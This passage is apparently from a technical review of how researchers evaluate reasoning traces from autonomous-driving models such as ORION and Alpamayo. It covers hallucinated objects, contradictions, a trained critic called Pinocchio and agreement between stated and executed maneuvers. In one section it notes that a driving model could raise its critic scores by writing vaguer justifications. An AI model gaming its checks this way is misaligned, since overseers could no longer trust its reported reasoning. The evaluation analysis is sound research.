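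Each model drove each scene three times. Three language models, GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5, then labeled the reasoning traces. The prompt gave them the real object's type and position, so they only had to interpret the text. They recorded whether the trace mentioned the object, what color it gave for a traffic light, whether it contained anything invented, and what action it stated. Nguyen and colleagues used the majority label.

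A human annotator independently labeled 200 traces. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 for mentions and hallucinations, 0.95 for stated actions and 1.00 for light colors. The language models can handle paraphrase and negation, which a keyword list can't. With only one annotator, though, the comparison doesn't show how often two people would disagree about a vague phrase.

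The table gives the percentage of traces that mentioned the critical object, and the percentage that contained a hallucination, when the car was 10 to 20 meters away:

| Critical object | ORION: mentions / hallucinations | Alpamayo-R1: mentions / hallucinations | Alpamayo-1.5: mentions / hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 25.4 / 59.8 | 75.2 / 19.9 | 75.8 / 17.7 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 97.8 / 55.2 | 100 / 1.9 | 99.8 / 1.6 |
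| Stopped car blocking the lane | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100 / 39.4 | 56.9 / 39.7 | 71.7 / 11.7 |
| Red light | 100 / 1.6 | 51.0 / 18.1 | 50.8 / 10.7 |
| Green light | 99.6 / 11.6 | 43.5 / 18.0 | 41.8 / 14.6 |
| Stop sign | 83.8 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.4 / 0.6 |

ORION's figures for pedestrians in the lane are poor, although every trace included them once the car was within 10 meters. Its hallucinations were mostly vehicles that didn't exist. If ORION misclassified a pedestrian as a car, the error would count as both an omission and a hallucination, so the two scores are not entirely separate. Its hallucination rates would be even higher if Nguyen and colleagues had not excluded a phantom car that ORION regularly places 30 meters ahead.

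The comparison is uneven in two ways. ORION answers three questions at each step, while Alpamayo writes about a sentence, so ORION has more chances to mention an object or invent one. ORION also trained on data from CARLA, but NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expect Alpamayo to score better on images like those in its training data. Alpamayo still hallucinated less than ORION around pedestrians, which is fairly strong evidence in its favor for those scenes.

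Mentioning a traffic light is of little use if the trace gets the color wrong. Among traces that mentioned a red light within 10 meters, only 54 percent of ORION's gave the correct color, compared with 87 percent of Alpamayo-1.5's. Alpamayo-R1's traces often got green lights wrong. When the light was 10 to 20 meters away, 41 percent of the traces that mentioned it gave the correct color, and 38 percent did once the car had passed it.

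These accuracy figures leave out traces that never mention the light, so ranking the models by color accuracy alone would be misleading. Multiplying color accuracy by the share of traces that mention the light roughly estimates how often a trace contains the right color. For red lights at 10 to 20 meters, this is about 81 percent for ORION and 43 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. Within 10 meters the order reverses, with about 46 percent for ORION and 77 percent for Alpamayo-1.5.

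When the stopped car in the next lane was more than 20 meters away, all three models mentioned it in at least 98.6 percent of traces. As the distance shrank, ORION continued to mention it, while Alpamayo-R1's rate fell to 56.9 percent and Alpamayo-1.5's to 71.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to a "relevance filter," meaning that Alpamayo stops mentioning the car when it no longer matters. If so, a lower mention rate is better here, and a score like entity fidelity would penalize Alpamayo for correctly omitting the car.

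But both Alpamayo models mentioned the car more often again within 10 meters, at rates above 80 percent, and I would not expect that reversal from a clean relevance filter.

The car was also moving toward the edge of the camera images as it became irrelevant, so reduced visibility might explain the earlier drop. Many of the hallucinations in this scene were movements the real car never made, such as a parked sedan "overtaking in the left lane." The result also comes from a single scene that each model drove three times.

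These tests have one critical object per scene, so they show whether a model notices the object and describes it correctly, but not whether it would pick out the right object on a busy street.

### Which objects are relevant to the action

*CausalDriveBench*, from Fastcode AI, Renesas Electronics and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, classifies visible objects by their effect on the car. In its main example, a car approaches an intersection with a green light, a pedestrian near the crosswalk and a vehicle parked on the right shoulder. The green light is "active" because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is "dormant" because they don't affect the car now but would if they stepped into the road. The parked vehicle is a "distractor" because it is visible but irrelevant.

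Formally, an object X is active if removing it from the preceding two seconds would change the car's current state:

S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

S stands for the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. An object is dormant if it isn't active but could become active through one physically realistic change within half a second. Pedestrians and vehicles must also show some visible sign of intent. Someone at the curb moving toward the road qualifies, but someone standing near a crosswalk and facing away does not. Objects that are neither active nor dormant are distractors.

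The green light fits the formal definition awkwardly, because many drivers would still have proceeded if there had been no light. It matters because the car would have stopped if the light had been red, and the researchers use that comparison in their questions about the scene.

These categories correct a serious problem with entity fidelity. If a model writes "Proceed because the light is green" and the labels include the pedestrian and the parked vehicle but no traffic lights, entity fidelity is zero. The same sentence is complete when measured against active objects alone.

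To classify real scenes, the researchers took 3,189 short samples from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Claude Opus 4.6 used camera images, overhead maps and data on the position and speed of nearby road users to produce a causal scene graph. This diagram has arrows from each object to whatever it affects, including other objects. For example, if a red light stops both the test car and the car in front of it, a hypothetical change to green must let both cars move.

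Human reviewers checked every graph and corrected 46 percent of them. About 90 percent of the corrections changed an object's category, most often from a supposed cause to a distractor. This is a reason for caution about any grounding score that relies on a language model alone to decide which objects matter. The human corrections are also judgments, because nobody can observe what the driver would have done without the parked vehicle.

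The researchers selected 815 varied samples and used language models to write 7,285 questions from the graphs. Some questions ask which object is constraining the car or whether removing a distractor would change the car's behavior. Others ask what would have happened under different conditions. An audit of 365 questions found errors in three (0.82 percent).

About 83.3 percent of the questions have two possible answers and 16.7 percent have four, so random guessing would score

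0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25% ≈ 45.8%

The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. The best, Cosmos-Reason2, reached 70.6 percent, and four of the 13 scored below chance. Percentages for some of them were:

| Model | Active objects | Dormant objects | Distractors | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 (general-purpose) | 68.7 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 70.6 |
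| ImpromptuVLA (best driving model) | 69.1 | 63.9 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| ORION | 30.3 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 57.3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 32.7 | 36.9 |
| OmniDrive | 30.9 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 24.1 |

Guessing in the required format should score about 46 percent, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain OmniDrive's 24.1 percent. The grading program looked for "Yes," "No" or a letter and counted any answer it couldn't parse as wrong. A low score can therefore mean that the model misinterpreted the scene, didn't follow the format or tended to choose the wrong option.

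ORION's results suggest a habit of that last kind. It did well on distractors, where "no" is often correct, and badly on active objects. When two language models graded its explanations from 0 to 2, ORION averaged 0.19, the lowest of the 13 models. It seems to have answered many questions correctly without being able to explain its answers.

To estimate the effect of training a model to drive, the researchers compared four driving models with general-purpose models built on the same language backbone. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below its counterpart, while Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason2. The researchers attribute the range of these gaps to differences in the models' training rewards. Four pairs are too few to establish this, since the driving models also differ in their data and design.

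The 34-point loss is also weak evidence about the traces Alpamayo writes while driving. NVIDIA trained it to explain its own next maneuver, and it may have become worse at answering exam questions without becoming worse at describing what it is reacting to. ORION beat Alpamayo-1.5 by 20 points on these questions but hallucinated far more often around pedestrians in Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, which tested a different skill. A correct answer about which object matters also doesn't establish that the object affected the model's path. Researchers can test that by removing the object from the images.

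### Similarity to a reference answer

Another approach is to compare a model's reasoning with a reference answer. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,112 questions about robots and physical tasks, such as what a robot holding an onion in a supermarket should do next. The models answer in words and do not move a robot.

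For each question, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the reference reasoning, usually with the correct answer in its prompt. People then checked the steps and added or removed some. GPT-4o graded each tested model's reasoning from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, including spatial accuracy, safety and hallucination. One criterion, "faithfulness", is defined as how well a model's steps align with the reference steps.

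This measures agreement with someone else's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human answer keys applies here, because a reference can show how a problem should be solved but not how a particular model solved it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' own example, Gemini and Qwen both correctly identified an action as "withdraw bolt" but gave very different reasons. Those reasons cannot both closely match the same reference, although each model could have described its own process accurately.

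The grades seem fairly stable, although they could still measure something other than faithfulness. Replacing GPT-4o with another language model, Qwen3-32B, as the grader changed the average reasoning score of OpenAI's o4-mini only from 76.3 to 76.1 percent. Three volunteers gave Gemini's responses to 50 questions a score of 65 percent, close to GPT-4o's 60 percent.

Dissanayake and colleagues deliberately graded the reasoning without considering whether the final answer was right, and the reasoning and answer scores often differed. On questions from the HoloAssist dataset, o4-mini scored 80 percent for its reasoning and 44 percent for its answers. Either the grader gave high marks to reasoning that led to wrong answers, or the model's answers did not follow from its reasoning, and the reference cannot show which.

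Using one model to write the references may also favor that model. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote them, was among the models tested. On questions from the RoboVQA dataset, it had the highest reasoning score, 83.8 percent, although only 72.3 percent of its answers were correct. Cosmos-R1 answered 85.2 percent correctly but scored 79.1 percent for reasoning. Some of Qwen's advantage may come from writing in the same style as the references.

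## Scoring whether each step follows from the last

A trace can describe the street accurately and still recommend a maneuver that the description doesn't support. Reasoning has stepwise coherence when each step is supported by the one before it and contradicts none of the others. A reader can judge part of this from the text alone, so coherence takes less work to check than grounding, which requires knowing what was on the road.

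### Contradictions within a trace

The simplest measure is the share of traces that contain a contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 126 ORION traces by hand and found contradictions between the model's answers in 18 of them (14.3 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.2 to 21.5 percent, and it should be wider if many of the traces came from the same few drives. The rate was below 0.2 percent for the Alpamayo models.

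ORION gives three answers per step, so it has more chances to contradict itself. On an empty simulated street, its second answer listed a stationary car 30 meters ahead that "may influence braking distance." Its third answer was to keep following the lane, citing "the absence of other vehicles and pedestrians." Whether this counts as a contradiction depends on whether "other" is taken to mean "apart from that car."

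The car in this example is the nonexistent one that ORION repeatedly reports. If the 18 traces include ones like this, that single perception error could account for some of the 14.3 percent.

Alpamayo usually writes one sentence containing two claims, a maneuver and a reason for it. Two claims form only one pair that could conflict, while ten claims form 45, so Alpamayo's low contradiction rate is partly a result of brevity. A model that wrote "keep lane, the road is clear" every time would score zero.

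Counting contradictions within single traces also misses conflicts between traces. Nguyen and colleagues observed that Alpamayo's reasoning can alternate between incompatible decisions, such as turning left and turning right, from one step to the next, even though each sentence is coherent on its own.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) samples six traces for the same scene, with increased randomness, and uses a program to search them for incompatible claims. If one trace describes a red light and another a green one, at least one of them is wrong, and the program can establish this without seeing the images. It can't determine which one is wrong, so a vision-language model then looks at four camera frames and labels each trace correct, incorrect or unclear. This finds grounding errors efficiently but reveals little about coherence, because each of the six traces may be coherent on its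 own.

### Reasons that do not support the maneuver

Reasoning can also fail without contradicting itself, when its premises are true but its conclusion doesn't follow. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 traces from Alpamayo-1.5 for this problem. To meet their criterion of logical coherence, a trace must not contradict itself, and its stated reasons must plausibly justify the maneuver. For example, a slower car ahead and a safe gap in the next lane can justify a lane change. A trace that proposes moving into a merging vehicle's lane to yield to it fails, because yielding means leaving that vehicle room.

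Yu and colleagues found six incoherent traces, or 4 percent, compared with 43 that had grounding failures. That 4 percent is at least twenty times the contradiction rate that Nguyen and colleagues report for Alpamayo, but the results don't conflict, because Yu and colleagues used a broader definition and picked their scenes to cover as many kinds of driving decision as possible. They warn that, because of this selection, their rates describe only this collection.

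The labels also depend mostly on one person's judgment. After a joint practice round of 20 traces, one annotator labeled the rest and a second independently labeled ten of them. They agreed on the overall reliability of nine of the ten. If 4 percent of traces are incoherent, a sample of ten would usually contain none, so we can't tell from this comparison whether two people would recognize the same failures of logic.

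### Five checks on one trace

A model produces tens of thousands of traces in training, too many to read by hand, so Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, a critic called Pinocchio, to grade them. Pinocchio applies the five pairwise checks from their definition of faithfulness. They later use its grades as a training reward.

The critic is designed for traces with the three parts in that definition: description, justification and maneuver. The maneuver consists of one label for speed and one for steering. Twenty-four waypoints covering six seconds follow the trace.

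Take the fallen tree again. A good description would mention the tree across the lane, the empty lane to the left and the dashed center line. The justification would be that the car has to leave its lane to get past and that the dashed line permits this. The steering label would be "lane change left," and the waypoints would curve into the left lane. The trace could go wrong at any of the five checks:

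| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Scene to description | The description includes an oncoming truck, but the left lane is empty. |
| Description to justification | The description has a tree across the lane. The justification is that, because of the tree, the car should hold its speed and stay in its lane. |
| Justification to maneuver | The justification argues for moving left, but the label is "lane keeping." |
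| Maneuver to trajectory | The label is "lane change left," but the waypoints run straight into the tree. |
| Justification to trajectory | The justification calls for passing the branches at walking pace. The labels are "speed adapt" and "lane change left." The path moves left but slows only from 50 to 40 km/h. |

In the last example the path fits both labels, since the car does change lanes and does adjust its speed.

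Of these checks, only those from description to justification and from justification to maneuver test stepwise coherence in the strict sense. Comparing the scene with the description tests grounding, and the two checks that involve the trajectory test reasoning-action agreement.

### Traces with known and unknown faults

To train the critic on both good and bad reasoning, Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 traces, 10,000 from each of four sources. They excluded any driving record that the driving model had seen in training.

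Google's Gemini model wrote some of the reasoning traces for recorded drives. These were mostly consistent, although Gemini sometimes made mistakes. Other traces came from the driving model itself after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its errors occurred naturally, such as a justification that contradicts the description about a signal's state.

For the third source, a program replaced one part of a trace with the same part from another record. It made 2,500 swaps each for descriptions, justifications, maneuvers and waypoints. The other record had to have a different maneuver label, so that the swap would usually cause a real mismatch.

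For the fourth, Gemini rewrote one part of a trace to break a chosen link while keeping the text fluent. It might change the description so that the justification loses its main premise, or write a persuasive justification for a different maneuver. The instructions ruled out contradictions that a keyword search could catch. This matters because a critic trained only on crude swaps could learn to detect when two passages come from different streets without learning to check whether one supports the other.

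Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled every trace, including the deliberately damaged ones, as consistent or inconsistent on each check. It received the text, a camera frame, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. A trace passed overall only if it passed all five checks.

### What the labels for one check measure

The paper's main text defines the second check as whether the description supports the justification. But the instructions in its appendix tell Gemini to ignore the description and judge whether the things mentioned in the justification are visible in the camera image. The appendix also calls the check "image-to-justification" when it compares Gemini's labels with people's.

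The difference matters for coherence. One justification in the table cites the fallen tree as a reason to hold speed and stay in the lane. It passes because the tree is visible. If the maneuver is "lane keeping" and the waypoints run straight ahead, the remaining checks pass too. A judge that followed the printed instructions literally would give full marks to a trace whose plan drives the car into the tree.

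Some of the deliberately damaged traces would also get the wrong label. When Gemini rewrites a description so that it no longer supports the justification, the justification still matches the unchanged camera image. Under the printed instructions, the trace therefore fails on grounding but passes the check that the rewrite was meant to make it fail.

The instructions for checking the remaining link, from justification to maneuver, are lenient. Gemini should mark a failure only if the justification explicitly describes a maneuver that unambiguously contradicts the label. A vague justification passes, and it also passes the comparison with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about movement. A driving model could therefore improve its scores on both checks by giving vaguer justifications.

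### Agreement with human annotators

Foutter and colleagues tested Gemini's labels against those of four people, who each judged 100 traces at all five checks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own overall rates of "consistent" and "inconsistent." The correction is necessary because two raters who call nearly everything consistent will usually agree, even if neither looks at the traces.

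On description to justification, Gemini matched the human majority on 79 of 91 traces, or 86.8 percent. The other nine traces had a two-two tie among the people and did not count. The published kappa of 0.523 implies a chance agreement of about 72.4 percent, the level that two raters would reach if each called about 83 percent of traces consistent:

κ = (0.868 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) ≈ 0.52

Raw agreement on scene-to-description was almost the same, at 78 of 90 traces. The labels were more evenly divided, so chance agreement was only about 58 percent and kappa was higher, at 0.683.

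The table gives the agreement figures along with the accuracy of the finished critic:

| Check | κ between two people (mean) | κ between Gemini and one person (mean) | κ between Gemini and the majority | Critic's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene to description | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.81 |
| Description to justification | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.523 | 0.78 |
| Justification to maneuver | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.832 | 0.94 |
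| Maneuver to trajectory | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.734 | 0.88 |
| Justification to trajectory | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.740 | 0.90 |

On average, people agreed least about whether the description matched the scene, but one annotator caused most of that disagreement. Without that person, the mean kappa among the other three rises to 0.69. For whether the justification followed from the description, it rises only to 0.57, so the disagreement there was more general. This second check was also the only one on which Gemini agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another.

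Foutter and colleagues defend these labels by noting that Gemini's kappa with the majority vote, 0.523, is about equal to the average kappa between two people, 0.526. This comparison overstates Gemini's agreement with people, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors and dropping the ties removes the hardest cases. The like-for-like figure, Gemini's average kappa with one person, is 0.385.

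The rarity of failures only partly explains the low kappa for description to justification. Chance agreement was nearly as high for justification to maneuver, at about 69 percent, yet kappa there was 0.832. The more likely reason is that the judgment is vague. A path's direction can be read from its geometry, and maneuver labels come from a short fixed list, but whether one passage of free text supports another depends on how much the reader is willing to fill in. If the justification says the left lane is safe, one annotator may accept it because no oncoming car is visible, while another may object that a single image can't show whether one is approaching around the bend. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem and chose to reject claims such as a "slower" lead vehicle when the relative motion was unclear.

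### How accurate the critic is

The critic is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Foutter and colleagues split every labeled trace into five training examples, one for each check, and trained the model to classify each example as consistent or inconsistent. They then tested it on 250 held-out annotations.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent examples that the critic passes and the share of inconsistent examples that it flags. A critic that passed everything would score 0.5, no matter how rare inconsistent examples were. Pinocchio scored between 0.78 and 0.94 on the individual checks and 0.87 overall.

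The critic would raise many false alarms on the step from description to justification, where it scored lowest. If it is right 78 percent of the time on both good and bad examples, and 31.5 percent of a model's traces actually fail the check, it would flag about 40 percent of all traces. Nearly four in ten of the flagged traces would be fine.

These scores also measure agreement with Gemini, because Gemini supplied the labels. If Gemini regularly misses some kind of error, the critic learns to miss it too, and the scores count that as correct. Gemini also wrote the reasoning from which the driving model learned its style, and it generated many of the deliberate errors. Having people independently label the critic's verdicts would be a much better test.

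### Scoring the supervised model

Foutter and colleagues applied the five checks to their driving model after SFT, using Gemini as the judge, on about 20,000 scenes recorded in Germany. The training data came from the United States. The pass rates were:

| Check | Traces that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Scene to description | 48.0 |
| Description to justification | 68.5 |
| Justification to maneuver | 95.1 |
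| Maneuver to trajectory | 60.1 |
| Justification to trajectory | 43.2 |
| All five | 27.7 |

If failures at the five checks were independent, the share of traces that passed all of them would be the product of the individual rates:

0.480 × 0.685 × 0.951 × 0.601 × 0.432 ≈ 0.081

The actual share is more than three times the predicted 8 percent, so failures must cluster in the same traces. The pattern is similar on about 15,000 scenes from the United States, where the product is about 10 percent and the reported rate is 31.8 percent.

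Failures tend to cluster in the same traces. The five failure rates add up to an average of 1.85 failures per trace. Since 27.7 percent of traces have none, the others average about 2.6. If failures were independent, traces with at least one would average about 2.0.

Some clustering is unavoidable because the checks share parts. A path that wanders across the road will probably match neither the maneuver nor the justification, and this model's paths were on average 6.1 meters from the human driver's. A misread image can make both the description and the justification wrong. Gemini, the judge, may also add to the clustering because it evaluated all the checks together. Its instructions were to treat them separately, but finding one serious error may still have made it more likely to find another.

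Two models with the same pass rate on every check could therefore get very different all-or-nothing scores, depending on whether their failures occur in the same traces. With these five pass rates, the overall rate could be as low as zero, if every trace had at least one failure, or as high as 43.2 percent, if all the other failures occurred in traces that also failed the justification-to-trajectory check.

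The overall rate is also a poor guide to what an engineer should fix. Mismatches between justification and trajectory are the most common failure, but eliminating all of them could not raise the rate above 48.0 percent, because more than half of the traces would still misdescribe the scene. The size of the increase would depend on how often the two failures occur together, which can't be determined from the published rates.

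The most common failures concern grounding and the trajectory, so 27.7 percent is not the share of traces with coherent reasoning. Only one check clearly compares two parts of the text, the justification and the maneuver, and only 4.9 percent of traces fail it. Yu and colleagues found a similar share of incoherent traces in Alpamayo-1.5, 4 percent, although the definitions differ. Outright breaks in logic seem fairly rare in short driving traces, except in ORION's three-part answers, but none of these studies tested thoroughly for reasoning that is merely weak.

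### A fixed format and a missing cause

The critic works only on traces with the three expected parts. Yu and colleagues give this typical Alpamayo trace: "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." The red light is both the description and the justification, so the critic has no link between them to check. Another model could split the sentence into parts, but it would have to invent some of the missing text, which the critic would then score too.

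Passing every check also doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the action. For example, Foutter and colleagues' training data includes reasoning that Gemini wrote for recorded drives. Gemini was given the camera image with the car's actual path drawn on it, along with a chart of the car's speed. They expected most of these traces to be consistent, and a good one would pass all five checks, but it could not have influenced the drive because Gemini wrote it afterward.

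## Comparing the stated maneuver with the executed one

If a trace ends with "stop for the pedestrian," a natural check is whether the car stops. Reasoning-action agreement means that the model performs the action its trace announces, whatever caused that action. *SSP* (2026), a framework for evaluating driving models, points out that the text and the path can agree on the same wrong action, so agreement doesn't show that the maneuver was a good one.

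The words in a trace are hard to compare directly with the coordinates in a trajectory, so researchers convert both into labels such as "decelerate" or "left." The rate of agreement they report depends heavily on how they convert them.

### "Slow down" at walking pace

Mayumu and colleagues search each trace for keywords in ten categories of action, then test the path against a threshold. They print rules for three actions:

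- For "stop," the car's speed at the end of the path must be below 0.5 m/s.
- For "decelerate," its speed must fall by more than 1.0.
- For "turn," it must move more than 1.0 meter sideways in the stated direction.

The second rule's formula uses a change in speed, but its threshold is in m/s², the unit of acceleration. A car that slows from 10 to 8.5 m/s passes if the threshold applies to the change in speed, but fails if it applies to average acceleration over Alpamayo's 6.4-second path, because the car would then have to slow by more than 6.4 m/s.

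Nguyen and colleagues use three classes (accelerate, maintain and decelerate) and let an output belong to more than one, because phrases like "maintain speed" are ambiguous. The classes assigned to a phrase depend on the car's current speed. Above 1.0 m/s, "slow down" counts only as decelerate. At or below 1.0 m/s, it counts as decelerate or maintain, since a car that has almost stopped can't slow much further. "Maintain speed" counts as maintain or accelerate at 5.0 m/s and above, but only as accelerate below that, where the plan is presumably to get up to speed.

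The action's class depends on the difference between the car's current speed and its controller's target speed. Above 1.0 m/s, a change of more than 10 percent counts as a clear acceleration or deceleration. A smaller increase, or no change, counts as maintain or accelerate, and a smaller decrease counts as maintain or decelerate. At or below 1.0 m/s, the cutoff is 0.1 m/s instead of 10 percent. The text and the action agree if they have at least one class in common.

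Suppose a car is creeping toward a crosswalk at 0.9 m/s, a slow walking pace. It writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and holds its speed. Under the first set of rules this is a mismatch, because the speed didn't fall. Under the second, the text means decelerate or maintain, the action means maintain or accelerate, and the two agree. The table gives the verdicts for this case and three similar ones, treating the 1.0 threshold as a change in speed:

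| Current speed | Plan | Mayumu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s | Hold speed | Disagree | Agree |
| 0.9 m/s | Stop | Disagree | Agree |
| 1.2 m/s | Hold speed | Disagree | Disagree |
| 1.2 m/s | Stop | Agree | Agree |

In the second row, the car does more than the text requires but still fails the first test, because it starts at only 0.9 m/s and cannot slow down by enough to pass. The second test is so lenient that it counts the car as agreeing with its text even when the text is "slow down" and the car speeds up from 0.9 m/s to 0.95 m/s.

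### Agreement about speed

Mayumu and colleagues used rules to check whether the car carried out the maneuvers stated in Alpamayo-R1's traces. 62.1 percent of stated stops and 69.0 percent of stated decelerations passed. In 50 of the 78 total mismatches, the model announced a stop or a deceleration and the car kept going.

The paper also reports a mean consistency of 48.3 percent, with "low consistency" in 53.3 percent of runs. These numbers are hard to reconcile with its other results. Every action with a separately reported rate scored above 48.3 percent, and 53.3 percent of 300 runs is 160 runs, about twice the number of mismatches. The score must penalize something besides mismatches, perhaps traces in which the keyword search found no action, but the paper doesn't define the score or give counts for each action. So the 48.3 percent does not mean that the car did what it wrote about half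 the time.

The failure rate for stops may also be too high, because the rule requires the car to have nearly stopped by the end of the path. A car braking from 15 m/s (54 km/h) at a comfortable 2 m/s² is still moving at 2.2 m/s after 6.4 seconds, so it fails even though it is making the stop described in its text.

The action decoder in NVIDIA's design outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second. This casts doubt on Mayumu and colleagues' suggestion that the decoder has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed.

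Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement about speed in their CARLA scenes. To keep a long wait at a red light from dominating the average, they divided each route into one-meter segments and gave every segment equal weight. More than 20 meters from the critical object, ORION's agreement was 87 to 100 percent and the Alpamayo models' was 72 to 100 percent. Closer to the object, the models diverged. Each cell below gives the percentage at 10 to 20 meters, then within 10 meters:

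| Critical object | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82 / 79 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94 / 92 | 59 / 40 | 56 / 47 |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 92 / 90 | 64 / – | 13 / – |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100 / 98 | 50 / 74 | 82 / 52 |
| Red light | 83 / 77 | 84 / 87 | 67 / 96 |
| Green light | 84 / 88 | 86 / 62 | 55 / 50 |
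| Stop sign | 74 / 76 | 92 / 59 | 100 / 95 |

Alpamayo's agreement collapses near crossing pedestrians and blocking cars, but for a pedestrian in the lane it is nearly perfect and better than ORION's.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the collapse to a delay in the text. The car brakes early and is already crawling well before it reaches the object, but its text still reads "slow down." This is plausible, but their rules count a car that holds its speed while its text reads "slow down" as a mismatch only above 1.0 m/s. The mismatches must therefore come mostly from cars moving slightly faster than that, so changing the cutoff could change the results considerably.

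The models also drove through different controllers, which may make the comparison unfair. Nguyen and colleagues collected 4,542 samples at speeds of 2 to 4 m/s in which an Alpamayo model's text called for speeding up or slowing down. The primary label for the action was "maintain" in all but one of them. If the controller's target speed is for the next tenth of a second, a car going 3 m/s would have to brake fairly hard, at more than 3 m/s², to count as clearly decelerating. Gentle braking would get the label "maintain or decelerate" and gentle acceleration "maintain or accelerate." The agreement between Alpamayo's text and actions at these speeds would then depend on the direction of very small changes in speed.

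### Agreement about left and right

Manalu and colleagues use a simpler test for steering. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labels each trace "left," "straight" or "right." They discard the "straight" traces and check which side the path ends on.

| Model | Dataset | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (92.6%) | 7.06 m |
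| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89.2%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (45.8%) | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (48.8%) | 0.27 m |

ORION stated a direction too rarely to score. Both Alpamayo rates are within the range one would expect from tossing a coin.

### The conflict over Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-R1. They report 100 percent consistency for both "keep lane" and "nudge," a small sideways shift, and conclude that the model's steering matches its stated maneuvers but its speed control is poor. Both groups used recordings from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. One ran 100 clips three times each, and the other started from 349 driving events and kept those with a stated direction.

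The two results overlap less than they seem to. Manalu and colleagues exclude "straight" traces, which removes most lane keeping from their rate, so the overlap is mainly nudges. Mayumu and colleagues' perfect score for nudges is suspect, because the only lateral rule they print is for turns. They also don't report the number of nudges or lane-keeping cases. If their program passed any action for which it had no rule, both categories would score exactly 100 percent no matter how the car drove. They don't say whether it works this way.

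The test by Manalu and colleagues has a different weakness. They don't state a minimum distance, so a path that ends two centimeters to the left may count as "left." Other papers do state thresholds. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) labels a sideways shift of more than 0.3 meters a nudge and one of more than 1.5 meters steering, while *AnchorReasoning* (2026) counts a path as a turn only if the car's heading changes by more than 25 degrees.

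They also don't specify a reference for left and right. If the reference is a straight line along the car's current heading, a bend in the road looks like a steering decision. In an example Yu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5, the stated maneuver was a nudge left around a trash bin. The endpoint test would count the path as a contradiction because it ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading. But the lane itself curved right, and relative to its center, the car moved from 0.96 meters right to 0.54 meters left, which matches the stated nudge.

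A slight bend is enough to do this. At 15 m/s, a 6.4-second path is 96 meters long. A curve with a radius of 3 kilometers, which a driver would hardly notice, moves the end of that path about 1.5 meters sideways, as much as the nudge around the trash bin. The endpoint also doesn't show when a car moves around an obstacle and returns to the middle of its lane within the 6.4 seconds.

Other researchers have noticed the problem. *DriveMA* (2026) derives maneuver labels from recorded paths but acknowledges that the path's shape alone can't reliably distinguish some lateral maneuvers. Foutter and colleagues tell their annotation model that a sideways offset in an overhead plot is not by itself evidence of a maneuver.

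The comparison between AutoVLA and Alpamayo is probably uneven for the same reason. The 7-meter gap between AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths suggests that many are turns at intersections, which a slight bend can't hide. The Alpamayo traces that Manalu and colleagues print as examples of stated directions describe nudges, although the paper doesn't report how common nudges were.

Bends still don't fully explain the coin-toss result. Roads curve both ways, so in a large sample the bends should roughly cancel and leave a gap of a meter or two between left and right nudges. The measured gap was 0.27 meters for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.01 for Alpamayo-1.5. This could be chance, because the samples had 121 and 155 scenes and a bend can move an endpoint by several meters. It could also mean that the executed maneuver often differs from the stated one. Rescoring the same scenes relative to the lane would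 help determine which.

### Measuring against the lane

Yu and colleagues did this kind of scoring for Alpamayo-1.5, though on different scenes. For each of the 100 traces that had passed their checks for grounding, safety and coherence, people judged whether the path performed the stated maneuver, and it did in 74 cases. This rate can't be compared directly with 71 of 155, because it covers speed as well as steering and the screening removed most of the traces with a stated lane change. Still, the result suggests that the endpoint test makes the model look worse than it is.

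They then tested how well automatic methods reproduce the human verdicts. One method matched labels by rule, following NVIDIA's description of how it rewards agreement in training. It flagged 22 of the 100 pairs as mismatches, close to the true count of 26. But only 9 of those 22 were real mismatches, and it missed the other 17. A study that used these rules would report a reasonable overall rate of agreement but be wrong about most of the pairs it flagged.

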